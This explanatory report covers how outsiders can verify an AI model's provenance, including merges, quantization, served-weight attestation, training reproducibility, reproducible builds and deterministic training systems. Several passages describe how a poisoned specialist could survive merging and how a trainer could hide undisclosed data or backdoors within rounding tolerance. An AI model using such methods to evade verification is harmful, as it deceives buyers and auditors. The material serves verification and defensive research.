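A match proves that the merged model came from these five specialists, but not how they were trained. This gap is more serious under the RAM rule for a buyer who fears a backdoor. Ordinary averaging would shrink one poisoned specialist's changes to a fifth of their size, while RAM keeps them at full size wherever no other specialist changed the same weights. The later fine-tuning might weaken such a backdoor, but a buyer can't rely on that.

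The specialists' test scores don't reliably predict the merged model's either. The merged model scored 68.1 percent on the web-search test BrowseComp, compared with 62.5 for the specialist, but only 19.5 on a banking test where the specialist scored 24.0.

### Converting to fewer bits

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. The 375-billion-parameter model takes 706 gibibytes in 16-bit form, 364 in the 8-bit format FP8 and 214 in the 4-bit format NVFP4. According to the model card for the 8-bit build, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, each block of 128 × 128 converted weights shares one scale factor. The developers converted only the routed subnetworks, which hold 97 percent of the parameters. Each token uses a few of these subnetworks.

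A verifier with the 16-bit files and the same conversion software should be able to reproduce the 8-bit weights. The 4-bit build also requires a calibration set, which is sample text the developers ran through the model to set a scale for the values that pass between layers. They sent every sample token through every subnetwork, which the model never does in normal use, so a verifier who had the right text but used normal routing could get different scales.

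Leaving out a small detail, such as the converter's version, can make the check fail. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* describes an attempt to rebuild published files for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Converting the model to another file format while keeping 16-bit weights reproduced the published file bit for bit, twice, on a different machine. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata, so the file's digest would have changed even though the model had not.

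The attempt to reproduce the quantized weights failed. The model card did not state the number format chosen for each part of the network or whether the compiler had fused multiplications and additions into single operations, which changes the rounding. Both details would fit in a line or two. A test for shared origin may link the files without them. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), quantized copies of GPT-2 scored 0.999 on a similarity measure whose maximum is 1.

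### The links in K2-Horizon's chain

The release includes the merging code and 68 checkpoints of the largest model, covering every training stage. The table lists the steps from pre-training to the smaller builds.

| Link | Can an outsider recompute it? | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Four pre-training checkpoints → averaged model | Yes, cheaply | All four checkpoints, the average and the number format |
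| Averaged model → mid-trained model | No; 57,000 steps on 1.9 trillion tokens | The original data and their order, even to repeat part of it |
| Mid-trained model → five specialists | No | A full record of attempts, scores and batches |
| Five specialists → merged model | Yes, in minutes, perhaps with small rounding differences | The mid-trained model, all five specialists and the merging code |
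| Merged model → final 16-bit model | No; 8.6 days of fine-tuning | The original examples and their order, even to repeat part of it |
| Final model → 8-bit build | Yes, from the released weights | The conversion software and its settings |
| Final model → 4-bit build | Yes, with one more input | The same, plus the calibration set |

The three links that nobody can recompute are the ones where new data enter the model. An outsider can still study the logs and code for these stages, or test the checkpoints before and after each stage to see whether the change in behavior is plausible. The chain differs for other models in the family. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model had no reinforcement learning, so its developers fine-tuned the mid-trained model directly.

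### The model tested and the model released

A developer with several versions of a model can release one and report the score of another. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The rating was for "an experimental chat version", not the model Meta released. The announcement outlines Maverick's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not explain how the two versions differed.

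LMArena said on April 8 that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced on a programmer's blog, Willison 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, tightened its policies and promised to rank the downloadable version. In these comparisons, the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

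Meta told The Verge that the entry was a chat-optimized version and that it experiments with many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* criticizes the company but concedes that LMArena did not expressly forbid customized models, which leaves the title's blunt accusation open to dispute. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard, according to a user's April 11 post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

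Meta's announcement labeled the version behind the rating, so a careful reader could have noticed that it differed from the released one. But readers could not tell from the label how much the two versions differed. A digest of the tested weights, printed beside the score, would have let anyone who downloaded the released weights see that they did not match. LMArena could have confirmed that digest only if it had run the weights itself.

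Smaller gaps are common. The card for K2-Horizon's 8-bit build prints the 16-bit model's benchmark table, including its score of 70.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The developers compared the two builds on seven other tests, and the scores were within 0.7 points on each, but they give no Terminal-Bench result for the 8-bit build. A large drop on Terminal-Bench is unlikely given those results, but a buyer who needs a command-line agent would still need to test the build directly. Another card, IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, is for a build made from a "Stage1" checkpoint and states that the final checkpoint is still to come.

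### Which weights a server is running

Many people use a model through a company's server and never receive the files. The company could serve a quantized build, or a different model, under the same name. A signature on the published files cannot show these users which files the server loaded.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models, describes its open-source tool Modelwrap. The tool relies on a secure enclave, a part of a machine that the hardware isolates even from the machine's operator. When an enclave starts, the hardware signs a report on the software inside. The weights load later, so an ordinary report does not cover them. Modelwrap closes this gap in four steps.

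1. The tool downloads a specific version of the model and packs it into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes and builds a Merkle tree over them. The root is the public commitment to the weights.
2. The operator passes the root to the enclave's operating system as a startup setting. The hardware's signed report covers startup settings, so it now covers the root.
3. Whenever the server reads a block of weights, the operating system hashes the block and checks it against the root. If the block doesn't match, the read fails.
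4. The user's software checks the signed report and compares its root with the published one.

Anyone can run the tool on the same download and confirm the root if the weights are public, but with private weights, users can confirm only that the model stays the same between requests. Tinfoil found that the tree adds about 0.8 percent to storage and makes loading from a fast disk take about 80 percent longer. Once the weights are in the processor's memory, the model answers at full speed. Users must also check the software listed in the report, because some server programs can quantize weights as they load them.

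A check like this could have exposed the Maverick mismatch if Meta had served its leaderboard entry from such an enclave, because the entry's root would have differed from that of the downloadable weights. It reveals nothing about training, because Modelwrap starts from finished files. If someone had poisoned one of K2-Horizon's five specialists before the merge, the released model would still have a valid root, and every user's check would succeed.

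## Why rerunning the same pipeline gives different weights

Even if a developer records every edit, restart, merge and conversion, a verifier who repeats them with the same code, data and seed will usually get different weights. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on hardware and software details that few training records cover.

### Rounding and the order of addition

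Processors do most training arithmetic in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,001 rounds back to 100,000,000. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

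(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative, so regrouping the terms can change the sum. The error is usually small, often a single unit in the last digit, but one output of a matrix multiplication in a large model can be a sum of thousands of products, and a training step computes a vast number of such outputs.

Developers often train in shorter formats, which round more coarsely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders. The results agree in 32-bit arithmetic, but in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight binary digits, one order gives about 1.0078 and the other gives exactly 1.

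### What changes the rounding

Inside a graphics processor, thousands of threads each add up part of a long sum, and the processor then combines the parts. The order of addition depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out an operation such as a matrix multiplication. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) identify this order as the main influence on the exact bits of a result. Tuning software often measures the speed of many versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, so a small difference in timing can make it pick a version with a different order on the next run. Some kernels also let threads add to a shared total as soon as they finish. The order then depends on which thread finishes first, so the same kernel on the same processor can give a different total each time.

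Processors can compute a × b + c with one fused instruction that rounds once, or with a multiplication and an addition that each round. With three decimal digits, 1.23 × 1.01 − 1.24 gives 0 if the processor first rounds the product from 1.2423 to 1.24, and 0.0023 if it doesn't. The compiler determines which operations are fused, and Donaghy and colleagues note that this varies with the hardware. Hardware also differs in how it treats subnormals, the numbers closest to zero (within about 10⁻³⁸ of it in the 32-bit format). Apple's graphics processors replace them with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default.

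A seed fixes the random numbers only for a particular generator on particular hardware. Nvidia's generator produces numbers in parallel, so the number at a given position can depend on how the software divides the work. When Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, PyTorch's standard function gave different random numbers for long inputs despite the same seed. They therefore wrote their own version of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

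A new version of a library or compiler can change any of these choices. According to Yang and colleagues, Intel promises identical results from its oneMKL mathematics library only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same. PyTorch's guarantee covers only a single release on a single platform.

Large runs also split each step across many processors. In data parallelism, each processor handles part of the batch and the system adds up their gradients. In tensor parallelism, processors share individual matrix multiplications. In both cases, changing the number of processors can regroup the additions. The software that combines results across processors also chooses its method based on message size, the number of processors and the network between them, as Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CertiSum*. Some splits don't change the results.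 *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs whether one, two or four processors shared a model's layers, because each processor only passes its finished results to the next.

If a run restarts on a different cluster, the data order can change too, because each data-loading worker usually has its own random number generator, share of the files and queue of prepared batches. A new data order is a larger change than a rounding difference, because the model learns from different examples at each step.

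### Determinism and bitwise reproducibility

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine and software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different hardware. A deterministic computation may not be bitwise reproducible. Suppose two machines add 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. One always adds from left to right, loses the 1 to rounding, and gets 0, while the other always adds the two large numbers first and gets 1. Each machine is deterministic, but the result is not bitwise reproducible because it depends on which machine runs the computation.

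Rhyner and colleagues observed the same thing in real training. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on AMD and Nvidia processors from the same starting state and with the same batches, using each vendor's own matrix software. On each vendor's hardware, runs on one and four processors gave identical losses. Between vendors, the losses differed starting at the first step, typically by 0.75 percent on web text and at worst by 13.3 percent. This is partly because vendors round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently, so adding in the same order can still give different bits.

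A verifier doesn't need the developer's own processors. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* found that finished models gave identical outputs when run on different cards of the same type.

Making training deterministic takes effort even on one cluster. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, says that full determinism generally requires the same number of processors, the same division of work and the same library versions. With the two main determinism settings on, two components of one model design, DeepSeek-V4, still gave different results from run to run. The configuration that AMD measured as repeatable fits in memory only with short texts, and the guide calls it a test harness and "not a training recipe". AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging but advises against it for production runs because it is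 slower, so many honest developers have probably trained without it.

### How far reruns drift apart

Rerunning a pipeline can produce very different weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that its developers trained twice with the same seed, code and settings. The cosine similarity of the two sets of weights (1 for the same direction, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.110, compared with 0.0004 for two models with different seeds. In a shorter test with three runs, the weights already differed after one step. Two of these runs shared a machine, and the third used another machine with the same type of processor. After 100 steps, the distance between weights from different machines was within about 7 percent of the distance between weights from the same machine.

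Some model designs magnify rounding differences more than others. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) compared 80 small training runs, most of them of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, as in K2-Horizon's largest model. Xin changed one thing at a time and compared the effect on the model's predictions with the effect of a new seed. After eight training steps, dividing the work among processors differently had changed the predictions about one 25-millionth as much as a new seed would have. By the end of training, after 1,221 steps, it had changed them 80 percent as much. Changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount had the same effect. The loss on held-out text hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed.

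The router causes most of this drift. Two subnetworks often have nearly equal scores for a token, so a difference in the last digit can change which one receives the token. That changes the subnetworks' gradients, and the runs diverge. In 32-bit arithmetic, a dense model, which has no router, drifted only 12 percent as far as it would have with a new seed. In 16-bit, it drifted 58 percent as far. An earlier change also caused more drift. When Xin changed, a tenth of the way through, how a mixture-of-experts run divided its work, the run ended about 35 percent as far away as it would have with a new seed. When the change came 84 percent of the way through, the figure was only 2 percent. These models had at most 117 million parameters and trained on very little text, so the percentages may not hold for large runs.

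Lower precision makes drift worse. Rhyner and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B-Base on two and four processors with everything else the same. Before any training, changing the processor count altered 18 times as many of the model's next-token predictions in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, as in BF16. Repeating the two-processor run gave identical bits in both formats, so this was another case of determinism without reproducibility. They also moved an MXFP4 run to a new arrangement of processors every 40 steps. Its losses matched those of a one-processor run until the first move, then differed by up to 4.2 percent on web text. A control run that paused at the same points but stayed on one processor matched the original one-processor run exactly, so saving and loading checkpoints did not cause the difference.

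Differences in behavior can be larger than the loss suggests, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and a single changed token can alter the data for later steps. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended on solving the puzzle. They also measured how often the model admitted failure after a wrong answer, which did not affect the reward.

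Six runs used the same seed, data order and batch size of 32. They differed only in micro-batch size, the number of examples the processor handles at once before adding the gradients together. In exact arithmetic, all six settings would give the same gradient. The table shows the results after 300 steps.

| Micro-batch size | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 18.6% |
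| 2 | 35.4% | 51.9% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 83.6% |
| 8 | 41.2% | 78.7% |
| 16 | 36.5% | 84.8% |
| 32 | 32.7% | 64.4% |

Five repeats of a single configuration matched bit for bit, so the variation came from the change of micro-batch size. In a one-step test from identical states, that change made the two updates differ by only about 2 percent, with a cosine similarity of 0.99982. Changing the processor mattered as much as changing the micro-batch size. The admission rate was 78.7 percent on Nvidia's B200 and 20.4 percent on the older H200, though puzzle scores were similar. Across 20 runs with different seeds, the rate ranged from 25.7 to 90.3 percent. Feng and colleagues found no comparable spread in small tests of some other models, including Gemma and Phi.

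Other kinds of training show similar effects. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for investment portfolios, repeated one configuration with the same seed on the same device. Validation results ranged from −5.1 to +33.5 percent, which covers 72 percent of the range across 100 different seeds. In image classification and similar tasks, average accuracy can hide larger variation within individual classes. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues in which overall accuracy varied by up to 2.9 percent between identical runs, but accuracy on a single class varied by up to 52.4 percent.

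Test scores can differ even when the weights are the same. Yuan and colleagues tested finished models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always picking the most likely next token. Across these combinations, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier who compares the test scores of a rerun and the original therefore needs to test both under the same conditions.

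### Obstacles to rebuilding the environment

A verifier could avoid much of this variation by rebuilding the original environment, but the hardware may no longer be available. Meta trained OPT-175B on Nvidia's A100, a processor from 2020, and data centers replace their processors every few years. The difference between the B200 and the H200 suggests that a newer generation can't substitute for the original.

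Closed libraries are another obstacle. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel based on the matrices' size, using unpublished rules. Yang and colleagues worked out enough of its behavior to write open kernels that match its results bit for bit on three recent processors, apart from one bug they found in cuBLAS. Outsiders can evidently reverse-engineer such a library, but it took a research project, and training also depends on many operations besides matrix multiplication.

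Developers often publish a container image, which packages a program with its libraries. The image fixes the library versions but doesn't normally include the graphics driver, which belongs to the host machine. If the program doesn't include machine code for the graphics processor, the driver generates that code when the program loads. A driver update can therefore change the results even though the image's digest stays the same.

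Hardware faults can make an exact repeat impossible, even on the original machines. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* summarizes studies of large computing fleets that found defective processors corrupting data without warning, often only intermittently. If such a fault altered the weights during the original run, a rerun on healthy processors won't reproduce the error.

Many reruns would take too much computing to be practical anyway. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training K2-Horizon's largest model, which uses 23 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand processors that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about two months. The largest commercial runs take many times as much computing. A verifier who wants matching bits may also need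 the original number of processors, in which case running a smaller cluster for longer wouldn't work.

### The tolerance problem

So a mismatch after a rerun doesn't show that the developer made a false claim. The verifier could instead accept any result close enough to the original, but a tolerance wide enough to allow for the normal variation between reruns could also let a false claim pass.

Suppose a verifier reruns the whole training of the hypothetical Larch-1B and gets weights with a cosine similarity of 0.11 to the released ones. An honest rerun of a one-billion-parameter model produced this same similarity, but the verifier might also see it if the developer had added a few undisclosed documents to the data.

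One of Xin's experiments supports this worry. Mixture-of-experts training includes a rule that keeps the router from overusing a few subnetworks, and developers can apply the rule to the whole batch or separately on each machine. Switching between these options changes the training method itself. After eight steps, the switch had altered the model's predictions about 400 times as much as changing only how the work was divided. By the end of training, the two effects were nearly the same size, 0.282 and 0.280 on Xin's measure, so a verifier who saw only the final models could not have told the two changes apart. Xin didn't test poisoned data, but a few extra documents are also a small change early in training and would probably be just as hard to detect. Larger changes can still stand out. Using a different data order gave 0.512 on the same measure, and Srivastava and colleagues also found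 that data order changed the weights considerably more than the type of processor did.

The verifier can keep the noise small by comparing short stretches of training, but a trainer can still cheat within a tight limit on each step. Suppose the limit allows each recomputed update to differ from the recorded one by one unit. Rounding errors point in varying directions and partly cancel, so over 10,000 steps they might add up to about √10,000 = 100 units. A trainer who uses the full allowance to push the weights in one chosen direction can move them by 10,000 units. This calculation ignores the way training magnifies small differences, but the trainer still has an advantage when that is taken into account. Srivastava and colleagues cite attacks that exploited numerical noise to forge training records, and Donaghy and colleagues warn that the same noise could hide undisclosed data and backdoors.

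A developer can also take advantage of the noise without saying anything false. For example, it could train the puzzle model with all six micro-batch sizes and release only the version that admitted 84.8 percent of its failures. The model card could describe that run accurately, and an exact repeat would confirm it. But a customer who followed the same recipe with a micro-batch size of 1 could get a model that admits fewer than a fifth of its failures.

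## Reproducible builds and their use for training

Software developers have long faced a similar problem. They write programs as source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that users install. Binaries are so hard to read that few users could check which source code one came from. Attackers who break into the computer that compiles a program can add malicious code to the binary without changing the source, so reviewing the source will not reveal it.

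A build is reproducible if the same source code, build environment and instructions always give an identical binary. The developer publishes all three, and other people rebuild the program on their own computers and compare digests. If the digests match, an attacker who tampered with the published binary must have tampered with all the other builds in the same way.

### From the GNU Project to Debian

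The GNU Project, which wrote much of the free software in Linux systems, was working on reproducible builds in the early 1990s. The Bitcoin project was among the first to promote the practice more widely, and the anonymity network Tor adopted it in 2013. Both had good reason to use it because a tampered binary could steal a Bitcoin user's coins or reveal a Tor user's identity.

Debian, a Linux system with tens of thousands of packages, began making its whole archive reproducible in July 2013. By July 2017, more than 90 percent of its packages were reproducible. In March 2025, the live images for Debian 12 (complete systems that start from a USB stick) were reproducible too.

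Most of the differences that Debian's developers had to remove don't affect what a program does. Build tools often write the current time into their output, which can also depend on folder names, language settings or the order in which the computer lists files. Simple conventions fix many of these problems. For example, a tool can use a date from the source code instead of the clock, and sort files before processing them.

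Debian tests a package by building it twice under deliberately different conditions. If the two results are identical, the package is reproducible, but someone still has to rebuild the exact binary that users download to confirm that it matches its source.

Making builds reproducible takes considerable effort. Piergiorgio Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 17 experts for a 2022 study of attacks on open-source software. Ten rated the usefulness of reproducible builds as very high, and twelve rated the cost as high.

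### Thompson's compromised compiler

In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson described an attack that a reproducible build would not expose.

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker makes another change, so that the compiler puts both changes into any new compiler that it builds from its own source.
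3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting binary, and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the password to every login program it compiles and both changes to every new compiler. Two people who rebuild the login program with this compiler get identical binaries that accept the password. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code unless they wrote all of it themselves.

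David A. Wheeler published a defense against sabotaged compilers in 2005. The verifier compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been sabotaged, the final binary matches the suspect compiler's binary bit for bit, because two correct translations of the same source should behave alike even if their instructions differ. The defense works only if the unrelated compiler doesn't contain the same sabotage.

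### What carries over to training

A training run resembles a build. The code, configuration and data correspond to the source, the training software and processors to the compiler, and the weights to the binary. A verifier can compare digests and fix library versions for training as for any other program. With checkpoints, a verifier can also rerun one short segment of training and leave the rest to others, which is an advantage over ordinary builds. Several other conditions for reproducibility are much harder to meet in training.

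Rebuilding a large model takes far more computation than compiling a typical software package, which takes minutes on one computer. Marin, a project that documents its training in public, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expected the run to take about three months on 18 trillion tokens. The architecture and data are public, but rebuilding the full model would require a comparable cluster for just as long.

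Software projects can keep secrets, such as the private keys that sign their releases, out of the build and attach the signature afterwards. Secret training data can't be kept separate like this because they affect all the weights. The training code for *Reversible Foundations* covers everything from data preparation to the final 120-billion-parameter model, but users have to supply their own data, so they can test the method but can't expect to get the released weights.

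**Human intervention.** Engineers often intervene partway through training, which doesn't normally happen in a software build. Others can still repeat the run if the engineers record every change and the step at which it took effect. Differences in rounding may have helped K2-Horizon's largest model get past a loss spike after a rollback. With bitwise reproducible software, an unchanged rerun would have hit the same spike, so the engineers would have had to make a specific change they could record, such as skipping certain batches.

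Old source code usually stays available, but training data may not. In December 2023 the nonprofit LAION withdrew LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of captioned images, after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in it. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of that dataset. LAION later released a cleaned version, but training on it would give different weights. Court orders, expired licenses and requests to delete personal data can also make training data unavailable. The digest of a deleted dataset remains valid, but nobody can repeat the training with only the digest.

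### Determinism on the same hardware

A verifier can compare digests only if the training software produces the same bits when a run is repeated. On fixed hardware, this can add fairly little overhead, because the developer can keep most of the vendor's fast kernels and only has to control which ones run and the order in which they add numbers.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much full determinism slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Training steps took 1.6 percent longer on texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent on 4,096 and 8.2 percent on 8,192. Most of the extra time went into computing gradients for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Matrix multiplication added only about 0.8 percent.

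These figures are for a run in which each processor handled its own share of the batch. If processors also share individual matrix multiplications, the settings that guarantee a fixed order reduce communication speed by 64 or 89 percent, depending on the setting. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that even the faster setting could make each training step 6 to 10 percent longer. They propose a custom routine to avoid most of this slowdown.

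Nvidia's training library, Megatron Core, has a deterministic mode with a reported overhead of 2 percent, according to a comparison by Rhyner and colleagues. This mode produces bit-for-bit identical results from run to run, but only if the batch size, the division of work and the type of hardware stay the same.

DeepSeek rebuilt more of its software for DeepSeek-V4, as Yang and colleagues describe. It replaced Nvidia's closed matrix library with its own, which gives the same bits at any batch size. When the software computes gradients, each part of the processor adds into a separate buffer, and the software then combines the buffers in a fixed order. DeepSeek also turned off compiler shortcuts that change the rounding. It reported that its matrix multiplication was at least as fast as the standard method in most major cases. AMD's software was not fully deterministic for two components of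 the same design, so what a developer gives up for determinism evidently depends on how much of the software it is willing to rewrite.

To check a run like this, a verifier would probably still need the same type of processor, and for DeepSeek-V4 also DeepSeek's libraries.

### How Open-1B gets identical bits on different hardware

Gensyn, which is building a market for computing power, released Open-1B in September 2026. The company has a commercial interest in verification because its customers rent computers from strangers. It first developed RepOps, its library of reproducible operations, for the Verde protocol of Arun and colleagues. With Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues extended the approach to a whole pre-training run, which trained a 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s.

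RepOps is designed to produce the same bits on ordinary processors and on Nvidia and Apple graphics processors. It adds the terms of every long sum in one fixed order, and always rounds each product before adding it. It also replaces the numbers closest to zero with zero on every machine, because Apple's processors do this and the design requires all machines to match the least capable one. It computes the random number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on how a processor divides the work.

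The order of the data depends only on the seed and the lists of files. One random number generator picks the source of the next document (web pages, educational web pages, code, or science and mathematics). Another shuffles the files within each source, and another shuffles the documents within each file. The software joins the documents into one stream and cuts it into numbered windows. With R processors, window m goes to processor m mod R. Window 60, for example, goes to processor 12 in a cluster of 48 and to processor 4 in a cluster of 8, but it belongs to the same training step in both.

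The processors also have to combine their gradients in a fixed order. Each of the cluster's six nodes (machines) holds eight H100s, and the software adds the gradients within a node in ascending order of processor number. It then adds the nodes' results in pairs:

((g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃)) + (g₄ + g₅)

Ordinary processors and Nvidia's graphics processors can give different last digits when they divide by a number like six, so the software takes the average by multiplying by a precomputed value of 1/6 instead.

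At every step, the cluster also computed a digest of the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients on each processor. Gensyn released the step digests along with the dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

### Replaying one step

An auditor can repeat on one machine the computation that 48 processors did together. The procedure for a step in the main phase of the run is as follows.

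1. The auditor loads the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the data stream.
2. The software takes the place of each of the 48 processors in turn. For each one, it computes gradients on six small batches of four text windows and averages them.
3. It adds the gradients from each group of eight processors in ascending order, then combines the six groups in the same pairs as the cluster did. It holds only a few partial sums at a time, and can move idle ones to disk.
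4. It applies the optimizer, computes the digest, and compares it with the published one.

To reach a step between two checkpoints, the auditor must recompute every step from the earlier checkpoint. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single node, one H100 would need about 15 minutes per step, or about a day for the 100 steps between checkpoints. Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about 2.4 years, so Gensyn wants many auditors to divide the run. About 810 people with an H100 each could cover it in one to two days, though a volunteer with a laptop would take far longer.

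### What identical bits cost

The table shows training speeds on six nodes. The baseline is a well-optimized PyTorch version of the same model.

| Software | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | None |
| RepOps, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| RepOps, mainly 8-bit | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| RepOps, mainly 8-bit, with a digest at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

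Donaghy and colleagues put the overall training time at about five times that of PyTorch, but this excludes the time spent computing digests, which the released run did at every step. That run took 27.8 days of active training and would have taken about four at the speed of the PyTorch version. The slow network between the nodes also narrowed the gap, because it slowed PyTorch more than RepOps. On a single node, the 8-bit version was 6.8 times slower than PyTorch, even without digests.

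Some of this overhead is avoidable. Computing the digests took about six seconds per step, mainly because the software first copied the data out of the graphics processors. Gensyn plans to compute them on the graphics processors instead and expects this to remove nearly all of the delay.

The slowdown also affected the model's quality. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on ten benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 31.9. Open-1B did better on two of the ten, including a test of science questions. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the gap to shorter training, since they could train on only a tenth as many tokens. The 8-bit arithmetic may also have contributed. By the end of training, Open-1B's loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same batches.

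### Sums that do not depend on order

The 8-bit version of RepOps is faster than the 16-bit one partly because it multiplies integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available digits, so software can add the numbers in whichever order is fastest and get the same result. Two other systems from 2026 extend this idea.

CertiSum, by Rhyner and colleagues, works with the 4-bit format MXFP4, in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. If the software measures a row of numbers in units of half its smallest scale, they all become integers. A matrix multiplication then consists of sums of integer products aₖbₖ, which the processor adds in 32-bit arithmetic with 24 binary digits. If

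Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

no partial sum can need more than 24 digits. Nothing is rounded, and the order cannot matter. When all the blocks have the same scale, for example, the largest possible integer is 12 and the largest product is 144, so any sum of up to about 116,000 products is exact. Large differences between the scales use up this margin sooner.

Computing Σ |aₖbₖ| for every output would take as much work as the multiplication. CertiSum instead records three values for each row when it converts the numbers to 4 bits: the sum L of their absolute values, the largest absolute value M, and the sum Q of their squares. The smallest of LₐM_b, MₐL_b and √(QₐQ_b) is an upper limit on Σ |aₖbₖ|. If this limit is below 2²⁴, CertiSum keeps the processor's fast result. Otherwise it tries tighter limits, and if these are also too high, it recomputes the output exactly. On web text, 99.2 percent of the outputs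 needed no more than 24 digits.

In a test of 200 steps, CertiSum gave identical weights and optimizer states for Qwen3-8B-Base on AMD and Nvidia processors. Results on AMD processors were also bit-for-bit identical when Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of processors and the division of work every 40 steps. On larger inputs, training steps with CertiSum took 11.8 to 60.5 percent longer than with ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic, but were still at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training. On smaller inputs, they took up to 77.3 percent longer than with ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic.

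That is far less overhead than Open-1B's method requires, but the tests used at most four processors and covered only a short stretch of training. CertiSum also works only for training in the MXFP4 format.

Developers may adopt such methods for reasons other than audits, such as keeping reinforcement learning stable. Reinforcement learning usually uses one program to generate answers and another to compute the weight updates, and because of rounding, the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked near step 220, then fell from 34.3 to 2.2 percent by step 300. When they used their system UniMatch, which makes the two programs' results identical bit for bit, the model kept improving.

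Zhu and colleagues report that forcing both programs to add in the same order can reduce training speed by up to 91 percent. UniMatch instead has each processor compute complete outputs where possible, and converts the remaining partial sums to integers before adding them. Its steps took between 2 percent less and 4 percent more time than the unmodified programs' steps. UniMatch alone doesn't make a reinforcement learning run repeatable, because a verifier would still need a record of the generated answers and their scores. But a developer who uses it to keep training stable will already have removed much of the variation that makes audits difficult.

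### What Open-1B's matching digests prove

Donaghy and colleagues write that the run ends in a single digest, which "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared". But Gensyn computed this digest itself, so it proves little until others replay the steps and get the same results.

After each of the run's six restarts, Gensyn repeated some steps and compared their digests with those from before the restart. Because the run saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, these comparisons covered at most about 600 of the 80,957 steps (less than 1 percent), all on the original cluster. Donaghy and colleagues report no replays by outsiders, and nobody appears to have published any by early December 2026. Rhyner and colleagues point out that no replay on a different number of processors has been reported either. Open-1B can be audited but apparently hasn't been, much like a Debian package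 that has passed its tests but that nobody has rebuilt.

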